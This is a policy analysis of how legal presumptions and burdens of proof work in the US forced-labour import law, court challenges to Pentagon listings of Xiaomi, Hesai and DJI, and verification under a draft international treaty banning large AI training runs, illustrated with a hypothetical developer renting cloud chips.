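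The importer has to answer, even though it may be four or five contracts away from the cotton field. US Customs and Border Protection normally has five working days after goods arrive for examination to decide whether to release or detain them. If it makes no final decision within 30 days of that arrival, the law treats the goods as excluded, so official inaction counts against the importer. The importer can send the goods to another country, or protest and then go to the US Court of International Trade, but it pays for storage and may miss the season it bought them for.

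### Proving an exception and showing that the law never applied

An importer can answer in two quite different ways.

| | Exception | Outside the law |
|---|---|---|
| What the importer accepts | The goods have a link to Xinjiang or a listed company | Nothing |
| What it has to show | Nobody used forced labour to make them | They have no such link |
| Standard | Clear and convincing evidence | The Act sets no special standard |
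| Other conditions | Full compliance with official guidance and complete answers to every inquiry | Records that trace the materials |
| If it succeeds | Customs reports the exception to Congress and the public | Customs releases the goods |

The exception is extremely hard to obtain because the importer has to prove that no forced labour was used, in a region where independent inspectors cannot speak freely to workers. Customs reported no exceptions in the law's first years, which reflects the difficulty of the proof more than the number of goods that involved forced labour.

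Importers therefore usually try to show that the Act never applied. For a cotton shirt, they might supply purchase orders, production records and transport documents for the raw cotton, yarn, fabric and sewing. Laboratory tests can sometimes indicate where the cotton grew. If a spinning mill mixed bales from several countries and kept poor records, an importer may be unable to clear a shirt that contains only Texan cotton. An innocent cloud customer has the same problem if a compute reseller gives many clients the same chips and keeps no log.

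Strictly, the presumption should apply only once there is a link to Xinjiang or a listed company. In practice, customs can detain goods on suspicion of a link and ask the importer to disprove it. The importer then has to contest both the link and the presumed fact, and most disputes are about the link. A law on cloud accounts could easily end up working the same way. It might presume that an account linked to Orlan is being used to train Orlan's model, but if a provider could suspend any account that seemed linked, the customer would have to disprove the link too.

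### Shipments detained, released and denied

According to the US Department of Homeland Security, by August 2025 customs had stopped about 16,700 shipments, worth almost $3.7 billion, under the Act. It had denied entry to more than 10,000 and had released or was still reviewing the other 6,000 or so. If it eventually released all of those 6,000, the release rate would be a little over a third.

A release usually means that the importer's documents satisfied an official. If those documents were false, the original suspicion was right and the release was the error. A denial can mean that the importer ran out of time, could not get records from a distant supplier, or decided that a small shipment was not worth a lawyer's fees. These outcomes therefore do not show that customs is wrong about a third of the time.

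Suppose customs stops 100 shipments, releases 40 and denies 60. If all 40 releases were correct, and 20 of the denied shipments also had no link to Xinjiang, customs stopped 60 innocent shipments. If instead 15 of the 40 got through with forged papers, and every denial was correct, only 25 of the stopped shipments were innocent. The release rate is 40 per cent in both cases.

A presumption can also be wrong when the fact that triggers it is correct. If a factory in Xinjiang employed only willing workers, customs would be right that its goods came from Xinjiang, but the presumption of forced labour would be wrong. Such errors don't appear in the figures when the importer gives up on the exception, as nearly all importers do. The corresponding error for a cloud account would be to identify Orlan's subsidiary correctly but wrongly presume that its research project was a restricted training run.

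Counting shipments is also a poor way to measure mistakes, because Customs can stop 200 shipments from the same importer over one misunderstanding about a supplier, then release them all after accepting one set of tracing documents. Customs also chooses which shipments to stop, so the results are weak evidence about the shipments it lets through. To estimate the error rate, it would need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of decided cases, including those in which the importer never replied.

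### Which features would suit cloud accounts

The foundry rule has the best trigger for this purpose because it starts from the manufacturing process, which the company that must rebut the presumption can see. For cloud accounts, a presumption could reasonably start from the compute provider's billing and network records. A trigger such as "Orlan is somewhere behind this account" would be more like the one for Xinjiang cotton. Providers would have to answer for contracts they had never seen, and would probably avoid resellers altogether.

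The distinction between claiming an exception to a law and claiming that the law never applied is also worth copying. A customer should be able to clear itself by showing that its chips were too few, ran on different dates or had no connection to the suspected run. It should not have to prove these points to a demanding standard such as clear and convincing evidence, because they determine whether the law applies to it at all. Proof of a lawful purpose can come later and may fairly have to meet a higher standard, since the customer holds the evidence.

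An auditor who checked Pell's client list without revealing it would have much the same role as an approved packaging company that attests to a chip's transistor count. But an official who doubts the count can open the chip later and check, while a record of who used a cluster in March may be the only evidence of that use. An attestation about accounts would therefore be much less useful unless Pell had to keep its logs.

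Advance approval could spare regular customers from answering the same questions for every job, but a list of trusted names would favour large developers over start-ups. If officials made approval the only way for a customer to clear itself, as the bureau has for designers in Singapore, a new company could no longer do so by showing what it had done.

The treatment of a company while its case is pending is harder to transfer. A shirt is unchanged by 30 days in a warehouse, but a customer that loses 30 days on 8,000 reserved chips loses 5.76 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $11.5 million, and a later decision in the customer's favour cannot return the time. The EU's approach, which lets work continue under extra duties, harms an innocent customer much less. It suits rules that require reports or safety tests. But if the run itself is illegal, a developer that keeps its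 chips during a long inquiry may finish training before the authority decides.

None of the three presumes that accounts under different names belong to one project. The EU adds up all the computing behind a model, but somebody first has to report or prove that each account contributed to it. The foundry rule adds up the transistors in all the dies in a package, which works because they are physically together. The forced-labour law connects goods to a listed company through the company's own part in making them. An authority adding Account 2 to Account 1 would still have to prove that the two are connected.

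## Companies that challenged their government listing in court

When the Commerce Department put Alibaba's subsidiary Apex on the Entity List, Alibaba promised to use all legal means to protect its rights. Lawsuits over the Entity List are rare, but Chinese companies have repeatedly sued over the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". These cases don't involve rented chips, but they are probably the best guide to how an American court tests the government's claim that a company is tied to a forbidden party.

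The Defense Department has listed companies under two laws. It listed the phone maker Xiaomi under a 1998 law, and a presidential order then barred Americans from owning shares in companies on that list. It listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021. Companies on the Section 1260H list cannot contract with the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, and a wider ban on buying their products through third parties starts in 2027, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*.

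### What "substantial evidence" means

A court reviewing a listing reads the record that the department compiled and decides whether the listing was lawful, reasonable and properly explained. It does not hold a trial on whether the company has military ties. The department's findings of fact need "substantial evidence", which means relevant evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. Despite its name, this standard is lower than the balance of probabilities. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025), Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called it a "low bar" and noted that courts are even more deferential when national security is involved.

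A listing can therefore be lawful even if the judge would have decided the facts differently. If a judge reads the file and thinks it 40 per cent likely that a company helps China's defence industry, the company would win if she were deciding the question herself on the balance of probabilities. On review, she has to uphold the finding if a reasonable official could have concluded from the same file that the company does help. The standard has no official percentage, but the gap between the judge's view and the official's conclusion grows when a listing needs several findings. If she thinks the first is 40 per cent likely and the second is 40 per cent likely given the first, the probability that both are true is 16 per cent.

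Judges defer less to the department on two other points. They decide for themselves what the law means, and they judge a listing by the reasons the department gave when it made the decision, even if its lawyers later think of better ones.

### Xiaomi and the two-page memo

The department listed Xiaomi on 14 January 2021 without giving a reason. After the company sued, the department produced a two-page memo that relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. A Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, an award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and the company was investing heavily in 5G networks and AI, which have military uses.

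The 1998 law covered companies that the Chinese military or a government ministry owned or controlled, and companies "affiliated with" either. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the department did not claim ownership or control. It argued that affiliation could mean a common purpose, shared characteristics or a close association. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia chose a narrower meaning, under which an affiliate is a company that another effectively controls, or one under common ownership or control with others. The department's own regulations used much the same definition. Xiaomi did not meet this definition because two of its founders held three-quarters of the votes, and the record indicated that both were businessmen with no role in the military or the government.

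Contreras also found the evidence too weak for even the low standard of review. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the maker of a well-known chilli sauce and the head of an infant-formula company. The investments in 5G and AI were also weak evidence, since a phone maker that ignored those technologies would soon have obsolete products. Contreras worried that the department's reasoning would cover any Chinese company whose technology had a military use, and perhaps American companies with Chinese subsidiaries. The government's lawyer replied that the award and the investments had to be considered together. But a company with no military ties could easily have both, so combining them added very little.

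The memo also misquoted the law and gave no reasoning to connect the two facts to its conclusion that Xiaomi met the criteria. The government's lawyer conceded that he could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state.

On 12 March 2021, Contreras issued a preliminary injunction suspending the restrictions on Xiaomi's shares. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The government then agreed to drop the listing, and the court formally cancelled it on 25 May.

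### Hesai and the broader law of 2021

Section 1260H covers "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian companies and research to strengthen its armed forces. A company can qualify as a contributor in several ways, such as by having premises in an enterprise zone devoted to the policy. Having premises there is much easier to prove than control by the army, just as the amount of computing used to train an AI model is easier to establish than the model's capabilities.

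The department first listed Hesai in January 2024 on one ground, affiliation with a Chinese ministry. After Hesai sued, the department withdrew the listing in October and immediately relisted the company on four grounds. In July 2025 Friedman upheld the new listing on one of those grounds and did not need to rule on the other three. Hesai had built or planned development centres in two zones whose official documents promoted military-civil fusion, and under the law that was enough to make it a contributor.

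Hesai objected that thousands of companies might qualify in this way, including Amazon Web Services and Volvo. Friedman answered that the department must also show that a company contributes to the Chinese defence industry. The department argued that making any "dual-use" product, one with both civilian and military uses, was enough. Hesai argued that only military suppliers should count. Friedman rejected both readings and required a product or technology with "substantial military application", whether or not the Chinese military uses that company's version of it.

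The evidence for this second finding was thin. The department relied mainly on three documents. One was a business-database profile that did not mention the military, and another was an article about lasers that did not mention Hesai. The third, an article on the website Defense One, was much better, but the department did not add it to the record until after Hesai filed its main brief. Friedman also gave some weight to two government-backed research projects that Hesai had joined. One document reported that sensors of this kind had turned up on Russian or Chinese military vehicles, but Ouster, an American competitor, had made them. Friedman still found the evidence enough to support a finding of substantial military application, partly because he deferred to the department's expertise in military technology.

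### DJI's mixed result

The U.S. Department of Defense has listed DJI repeatedly since 2022. In its January 2025 decision, the department claimed that DJI was state-owned because three state funds had invested unknown sums in it, according to *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The department also claimed that DJI received state assistance, was affiliated with a ministry and had premises in a military-civil fusion zone.

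Friedman rejected several of these claims in September 2025. ChannelNews's *DJI Loses US Court Battle Over Pentagon Blacklist* reports that he found that ministries and the Communist Party did not directly control DJI, that a past state shareholding did not amount to operational control, and that the department had confused two industrial zones. But he upheld the listing because a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks.

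The federal appeals court in Washington decided DJI's appeal on 14 August 2026. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, agreed that there was substantial evidence of state assistance. The evidence was a news article reporting that these centres enjoy "many policy benefits". DJI's lawyers said it had never received assistance through this status, but the court would not accept a lawyer's assertion as evidence. It also rejected DJI's complaint that the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same status. The department did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one.

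At the time of the article, 1,636 companies had this status, about three times the number of entrepreneurs with Lei Jun's award, and DJI says they include food and clothing companies. The status is therefore weak evidence of a military connection. It still counted against DJI because the 2021 law covers companies that receive assistance through certain state programmes, while the law used against Xiaomi required affiliation. A court could therefore find similar evidence sufficient against DJI but worthless against Xiaomi.

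DJI won on the other finding, that it contributes to the Chinese defence industry. The department had blacked out every word of the report's section on this except the heading. Friedman had upheld the finding using arguments from the department's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court ruled that he could not supply reasons on the department's behalf, and sent the issue back to him.

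| Company | Official claim | District court | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Affiliated with the military or government | Probably unlawful (preliminary ruling) | No ruling |
| Hesai | Has premises in military-civil fusion zones | Upheld | Not decided |
| Hesai | Contributes to the defence industry | Upheld | Not decided |
| DJI | Ministries or the Communist Party control it | Rejected | Not decided |
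| DJI | Receives state assistance | Upheld | Upheld |
| DJI | Contributes to the defence industry | Upheld | Reversed and sent back |

On 7 August 2026, even under the broader law, another judge temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug makers. He found all three of the department's reasons factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

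### The right to see and answer the evidence

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same appeals court heard a challenge from Ralls, a company whose Chinese owners had bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama had ordered Ralls to sell the projects after a review by CFIUS, the government committee that examines foreign investments. The court held that Ralls had a constitutional right to notice of the decision, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut that evidence before losing its property, but no right to the classified evidence. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

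Four days after the DJI decision, the court applied the same principle to Hesai. Reputational harm alone does not create a constitutional right to be heard, but it can when combined with the loss of a legal right. Hesai had lost the right to compete for certain government contracts. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the department should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. DJI had lost a similar claim because its lawyers argued instead that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to argue because DJI led the world drone market.

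The department warned that companies with advance notice might hide their ownership or move assets to new entities. The court accepted that urgency can sometimes justify acting first, as when officials seize a yacht that could sail away. But the department had not explained why a publicly traded company already on the list would do either. The argument would be stronger against Orlan, the developer in the hypothetical case, which could move to another reseller or delete its logs within hours. An authority could reduce that risk by ordering the compute provider to preserve its records before notifying anyone.

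The appeals court did not require Hesai to show what evidence it would have submitted. Friedman had treated the lack of notice as harmless because Hesai had not identified any such evidence, but the appeals court pointed out that Hesai also had no chance to answer the department's evidence. The court still left the listing in place while the department corrected the procedure, and it did not decide whether the evidence was good enough. By then the department had published a new list that again named both Hesai and DJI. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the June update also removed ten entities.

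### Evidence that only the judge may read

Since December 2024, Section 1260H has allowed the department to show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. In DJI's case, Friedman may now read the blacked-out pages and decide whether they support the listing. The appeals court left him free to consider giving DJI or its lawyers some form of access.

A judge who reviews the Department of Defense's evidence without the company seeing it can check whether a document supports the department's claim, but may not notice that the document is about someone else. DJI received a copy of the department's internal report after threatening to sue. A month later, in its 2024 complaint, it alleged that the department had mixed up people with common Chinese names, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Drone-Maker Says DOD Confused Common Chinese Names* (2024). Whether or not DJI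 was right, a company can raise this objection only if it knows which people the department means.

The same problem would arise if an informant secretly told an authority that Orlan controlled the software company behind Account 3. The company could deny it and produce its ownership records. But without knowing who the informant was, it could not show that they were a former employee with a grudge or had confused it with another company. A summary that left out the informant's name but gave the dates and the alleged instructions would let the company check them against its own records. Alternatively, a lawyer with a security clearance can read the evidence, but usually cannot discuss it with the client and so may not know which details are wrong.

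### Why the Entity List is harder to challenge

Xiaomi, Hesai and DJI all relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export-control decisions from the APA's judicial review provisions. A company on the Entity List therefore cannot ordinarily ask a court whether substantial evidence supported its listing. It can still make the much narrower claims that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers.

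*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how narrow court rulings on these listings can be. The Commerce Department had put a textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, and the company argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. The appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit on its powers. The court did not have to decide whether the company had used forced labour.

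The right to notice may offer a better argument. The Hesai court relied on a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices forbidding shops to sell alcohol to a named woman. The Supreme Court held that she was entitled to a hearing before the notices were posted. An Entity List entry is similar, since it publicly names a company and forbids others to supply it without a licence. However, foreign companies with no presence or property in the United States generally cannot claim this constitutional protection. Hesai had a subsidiary in California, and Apex would have to show a comparable connection.

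A company that doesn't sue has to persuade the officials who listed it to remove it. The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, controls the Entity List. It can add a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities that harm US national security or foreign policy. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removal must be unanimous, so a single department can block it.

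Apex can ask in writing to be removed from the list and give its reasons, but it has no right to a hearing and cannot appeal within the Commerce Department if the committee refuses. It may find it hard to know what to write, because its statement that it never diverted chips does not rebut the claim that it might do so in future, and the department has not published its evidence for that claim. To fine Apex for a past violation, the department would have to give it notice and, if Apex contested the charge, a hearing on the evidence, even though a listing can do a company far more damage than a fine.

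### What a reversed listing costs

The Xiaomi case provides the best public record of the harm a mistaken listing can do. By mid-February 2021, the company's share price had fallen 9.5 per cent since the announcement, a loss of about $10 billion in market value, while shares of similar companies rose. A European customer cancelled a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would have to focus on other brands. Two senior recruits turned down jobs, and a senior finance executive resigned. These details come from sworn statements by a co-founder who was also a plaintiff, but Judge Contreras found the financial losses well supported.

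The injunction came three days before the restrictions were due to start on 15 March. Steptoe reports that the Treasury confirmed on 14 March that Americans could keep trading the shares for the time being. If the restrictions had taken effect, Xiaomi would have had to replace about $1.5 billion a year in financing from American investors.

These lists are partly meant to damage a company's reputation. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared a listing to a scarlet letter and observed that Congress created the list in part to warn others away. Holland & Knight (2026) also warns that companies on the Section 1260H list are more likely to end up on a separate list that restricts American investors. If officials treat the first listing as evidence for the second, one mistake can look like two independent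 findings.

A company that wins in court may get back little of what it lost. Xiaomi could not recover its losses from the Defense Department because the government is generally immune from such claims. A rebound in its share price would help people who still held the shares, but not those who had sold at a loss. Hesai was still on the list when it won its appeal, more than two and a half years after it was first listed.

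Xiaomi got its injunction 57 days after it was listed, which is quick for a lawsuit of this kind. A suspension of that length would cost the software company behind Account 3 about $21.9 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Unlike Xiaomi, the company might run out of money before a judge heard the case.

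## Proving a violation between states under a treaty ban

Hesai and DJI could ask a judge to review the case against them, but when a state is accused of breaking a treaty, often no court can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to search a data centre. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans training, because the accused government may own the chips, keep the records and decide whether inspectors can enter the country.

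The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction, has drafted such a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist and call their numbers best guesses.

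### Training limits and covered clusters

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The state reports the code, data and expected size; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medical technology |

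The ban's main limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, and several models released by 2025 exceeded it. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

The draft also regulates chips. A "covered chip cluster" is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. The threshold in the US remote-access rule is about 47 times as high.

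Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many chips would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. These times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Owners of small clusters could therefore do little forbidden training on their own, although *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that developers might combine such clusters.

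In the Orlan example, the 8,000 chips of Account 3 could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under four days, enough to reach this treaty's limit without counting the other two accounts. The dispute would be about whether the chips were training a model at all.

### Registers, inspectors and chips that must be switched off

Each state would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, move it into a declared facility and register it. The register would list the chips' location, number, type and connections, and their serial numbers where available. The state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

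An undeclared cluster would therefore break the treaty whatever it was running. An accuser would have to show that an unregistered site held more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which is much easier than proving what the chips had computed. The US licence requirement for chip shipments to Malaysia has the same advantage.

At declared sites, inspectors could stay permanently, install cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and re-run declared jobs. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. That rule makes it possible to act on doubt without accusing anyone, but an innocent operator could lose the use of its hardware.

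This could happen often in the early years. Ansari finds that the technologies most needed for checking a treaty are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. He argues that such hardware should at least reveal tampering, because a determined government could probably defeat any lock. The government would then have to explain the evidence of tampering, though that evidence would not show what the chips had done.

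### What the accuser would have to prove

Scher and colleagues' draft requires the coalition to presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits aims to create superintelligence. The draft provides no way to rebut this presumption. Read literally, it could cover a university that used 16 H100s for two weeks without permission, because that would exceed the 10<sup>22</sup> limit.

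The presumption concerns only the purpose of the training, so an accuser would still have to show that the training took place and how large it was. An undeclared cluster would not by itself trigger the presumption, because the rule on registering chips is separate from the training limits.

The draft does not assign the burden of proof for these facts or set a standard for finding a violation. It requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for an attack on a data centre, but defines neither term. A treaty could reasonably allow inspections on evidence that does not meet the balance of probabilities, but an attack should require much stronger evidence.

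Under the draft treaty, an accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. By the draft's figures, a forbidden run could finish before either deadline, in about 28 hours on 10,000 H100s or under three hours on 100,000. The complaint would often concern a run that had already finished, so a duty to preserve records would matter more than a fast reply, but the draft includes no general duty to preserve usage logs.

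### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would decide whether a state had broken the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would act only by consensus. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes.

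If the United States accused China, China could block the finding, but if both countries accused Brazil, Brazil would have no vote. The Council could invite other states to its discussions but would not have to invite the accused state.

A state could take a Protective Action without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence, or was about to, in violation of the treaty, and if the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state would first have to try measures such as sanctions. The Council would review the action afterwards. The need for consensus would therefore restrain an inspection more than an attack, which seems the wrong way round.

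### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows one state to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, but they reverse its voting rule. Under Article IX of the Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes at least 31 votes.

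| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an inspection | One state's request | Consensus of the Executive Council |
| The accused state's vote | None | A veto, if it is on the Council |
| Time allowed | At least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Yearly limit | None in Article IX | 20 in any one state |
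| Unfounded requests | The accuser may have to pay for the inspection | No specific penalty |

Taking away the accused state's vote would not fix MIRI's draft while the Council has only two members. If the United States accused China, the United States would decide alone. The convention also excludes the accuser, so nobody could vote. The draft allows the Council to grow, but it would need several more members before the convention's rule could work.

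The Chemical Weapons Convention sensibly divides the burden of proof between accuser and accused. The accuser has to provide the information behind its concern and avoid unfounded requests. The accused state has "the right and the obligation" to make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. It can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and propose alternatives to full access, but it cannot simply refuse access. The inspectors then report the facts they found and how well the state cooperated, though the treaty does not make poor cooperation proof of a violation.

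No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to know how well this would work under pressure. Governments may have feared retaliation, or feared that a clever opponent would clean the site before inspectors arrived and be found compliant. The second worry is greater for AI because chemical traces are difficult to remove from a factory, while an operator can delete a model in minutes and leave the chips looking the same.

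### The destroyed building in Syria

In September 2007, Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Other states later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep their nuclear commitments, that the building had been an unfinished reactor. Syria called it a missile facility. Within seven weeks of the bombing, Syria had removed equipment, demolished what was left and buried it. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused further access.

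The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concludes that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Several kinds of evidence supported this:

- The building's size and layout matched a known type of reactor in North Korea.
- Its pumps could have cooled a reactor of that size, and a missile facility would not have needed them.
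- Syria claimed that the pumps supplied a water-treatment plant, but it connected them to the plant only after the bombing.
- Soil samples contained processed uranium, which was unlikely to have come from Israel's missiles, as Syria suggested.

Some of the evidence was weaker. The samples contained graphite, a material used in such reactors, but the particles were too small to test whether the graphite was pure enough. The steel was suitable for a reactor but also had other uses.

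The agency did not define "very likely" or give it a percentage. It said that absolute proof of whether a state has complied is impossible, so it has to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the available information. Its governing board found Syria in breach in June 2011 and referred the case to the UN Security Council, as the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported, but the Council took no action.

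The agency was right about the reactor. Inspectors returned in August 2026, after the Assad government fell, and the new authorities took them to a second site. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) reports that the agency's chief described the reactor as nearly finished. The case shows that an international body can reach a sound conclusion without the accused state's help, although one correct finding does not show how often the method works.

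An investigator of AI training would have less evidence than one investigating a nuclear reactor. A reactor needs a particular building, pumps and materials, but satellite images of an undeclared data centre would not show what its chips were doing. Witnesses would therefore matter more, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection from retaliation and asylum for their families.

### Evidence that a government will not share

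Much of the case against Syria came from other governments. Two of them supplied images of the building's interior after the strike, and the agency obtained its own radar image to check them. The radar image was consistent with theirs, within the limits of its resolution. The check was valuable because the agency could not question whoever had collected the original images.

Under MIRI's draft, a state would have to publish a statement explaining each Protective Action, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It would not have to publish its evidence, which might expose a spy or a hacked network. The accusing state may be the only party that has read the evidence, whereas in an American court a judge can read secret evidence that the accused company cannot see.

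The draft creates a technical body that could receive intelligence in confidence. That body could check the intelligence as the IAEA checked its radar image, for example by comparing an informant's claim with electricity records. But the draft does not require a state to submit its evidence to that body before acting.

An attack can also destroy the evidence of whether it was justified. The IAEA regretted that force was used at Dair Alzour before the agency could establish the facts. If a state bombed a data centre by mistake, the strike might destroy the usage logs that could prove the mistake.

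### What refused access proves

Refusal alone did not lead to a finding against Syria. The agency had also asked to return to Dair Alzour and to see three other sites allegedly connected to it, but Syria refused every request. The agency reached a conclusion about Dair Alzour, where it had samples and images, but said it had too little information to assess the other three.

Cooperation helped Syria in a separate matter. Inspectors had found undeclared uranium particles at a small research reactor, and their tests contradicted Syria's first explanation. Syria then admitted to unreported experiments and, in April 2011, allowed a visit to the plant that had supplied the material. The results fitted the new explanation, so the agency returned the matter to routine inspection. A state that gives a false answer can still clear itself by providing evidence that inspectors can test.

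States also refuse access for reasons unrelated to the accusation, such as protecting a military base. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a site contains a secret training cluster, and that 90 per cent of guilty states and 60 per cent of innocent ones would refuse a full inspection. A refusal raises the probability of guilt only to about 14 per cent. If the accuser instead offers a limited inspection that protects other secrets, perhaps only 15 per cent of innocent states would refuse, while 90 per cent of guilty ones still would. A refusal then raises the probability to 40 per cent. That justifies further investigation, but the state is still more likely to be innocent.

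The IAEA offered Syria arrangements to protect its military information. Syria's refusal was more suspicious because these arrangements would have let it support its story without revealing everything.

Inferring hidden weapons from a state's obstruction of inspectors can go badly wrong, as it did with Iraq. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed years of such obstruction, as a precedent for Protective Actions. After the 2003 invasion, a US-led team searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

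### When a private company breaks the ban

Under general international law, a private company's conduct is not normally attributed to the state, but a state can break its own promise to prevent that conduct. MIRI's draft requires each state not to permit forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction. The accuser would therefore not have to prove that the government controlled the company, or even which company was responsible. If a forbidden run took place on Account 2, the state where the data centre stands would be accountable for it, even if no one could show that Orlan was behind Pell.

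Orlan, Pell and the data centre might be in three different countries. The draft's rules on forbidden research cover a similar arrangement, in which a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state is responsible for stopping the part that happens on its own territory.

A government may not know about all the AI chips in its territory. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Many owners of these chips would have reason to hide them from the Chinese government as well as the American one, so China could in good faith submit a register that was badly wrong.

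The draft is not entirely clear about such mistakes. States must "ensure" that all covered clusters are in declared facilities, which sounds like a guarantee, but for new clusters assembled from loose chips they need only make "reasonable efforts". A government that discovers a forbidden run must stop it and report it, but the draft includes no promise that this will protect it from sanctions. Such a promise would give governments a reason to look harder for such runs and make a failure to report stronger evidence of complicity.

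The penalties could also fall on people who had nothing to do with the run. Sanctions could affect a whole economy, and sabotaging a data centre could stop the work of all its customers. In the Orlan example, the software company behind Account 3 could lose its chips even if the accuser knew that only Accounts 1 and 2 had been used for the run.

### Objections about false accusations and secrets

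One objection to a ban is that states would use false accusations to harass rivals or cripple their AI industries. Scher and colleagues reply that their fast complaints procedure should settle most disputes before anyone resorts to force. Under their proposal, states may not use Protective Actions as a pretext to seize territory or change a government, and the Council can penalise a state whose action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. They argue that powerful states would act against such a threat anyway, so it is better to write the limits down.

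That last argument is fairly persuasive, but the penalties are a weak deterrent for the most powerful members. A finding against the United States or China would apparently need that country's consent. The safeguards also deal mainly with misuse, although an honest mistake can do just as much damage. Requiring the technical body to examine the evidence first, except in a real emergency, would reduce both risks.

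Inspections could also expose commercial secrets. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would have to let officials see all its code and training data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks. In their draft, officials would examine the data under supervision, the facility would log their access, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. Sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks and less on foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues also point to the IAEA, whose staff must keep industrial secrets and can face criminal penalties for leaks.

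These protections are hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that the technical body give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A French developer would therefore have to trust two governments whose own companies compete with it. The technical body could instead confirm that a run was lawful and release the underlying code only if a dispute arose, but the two governments would then have to trust its judgement, which the draft assumes they will not do.

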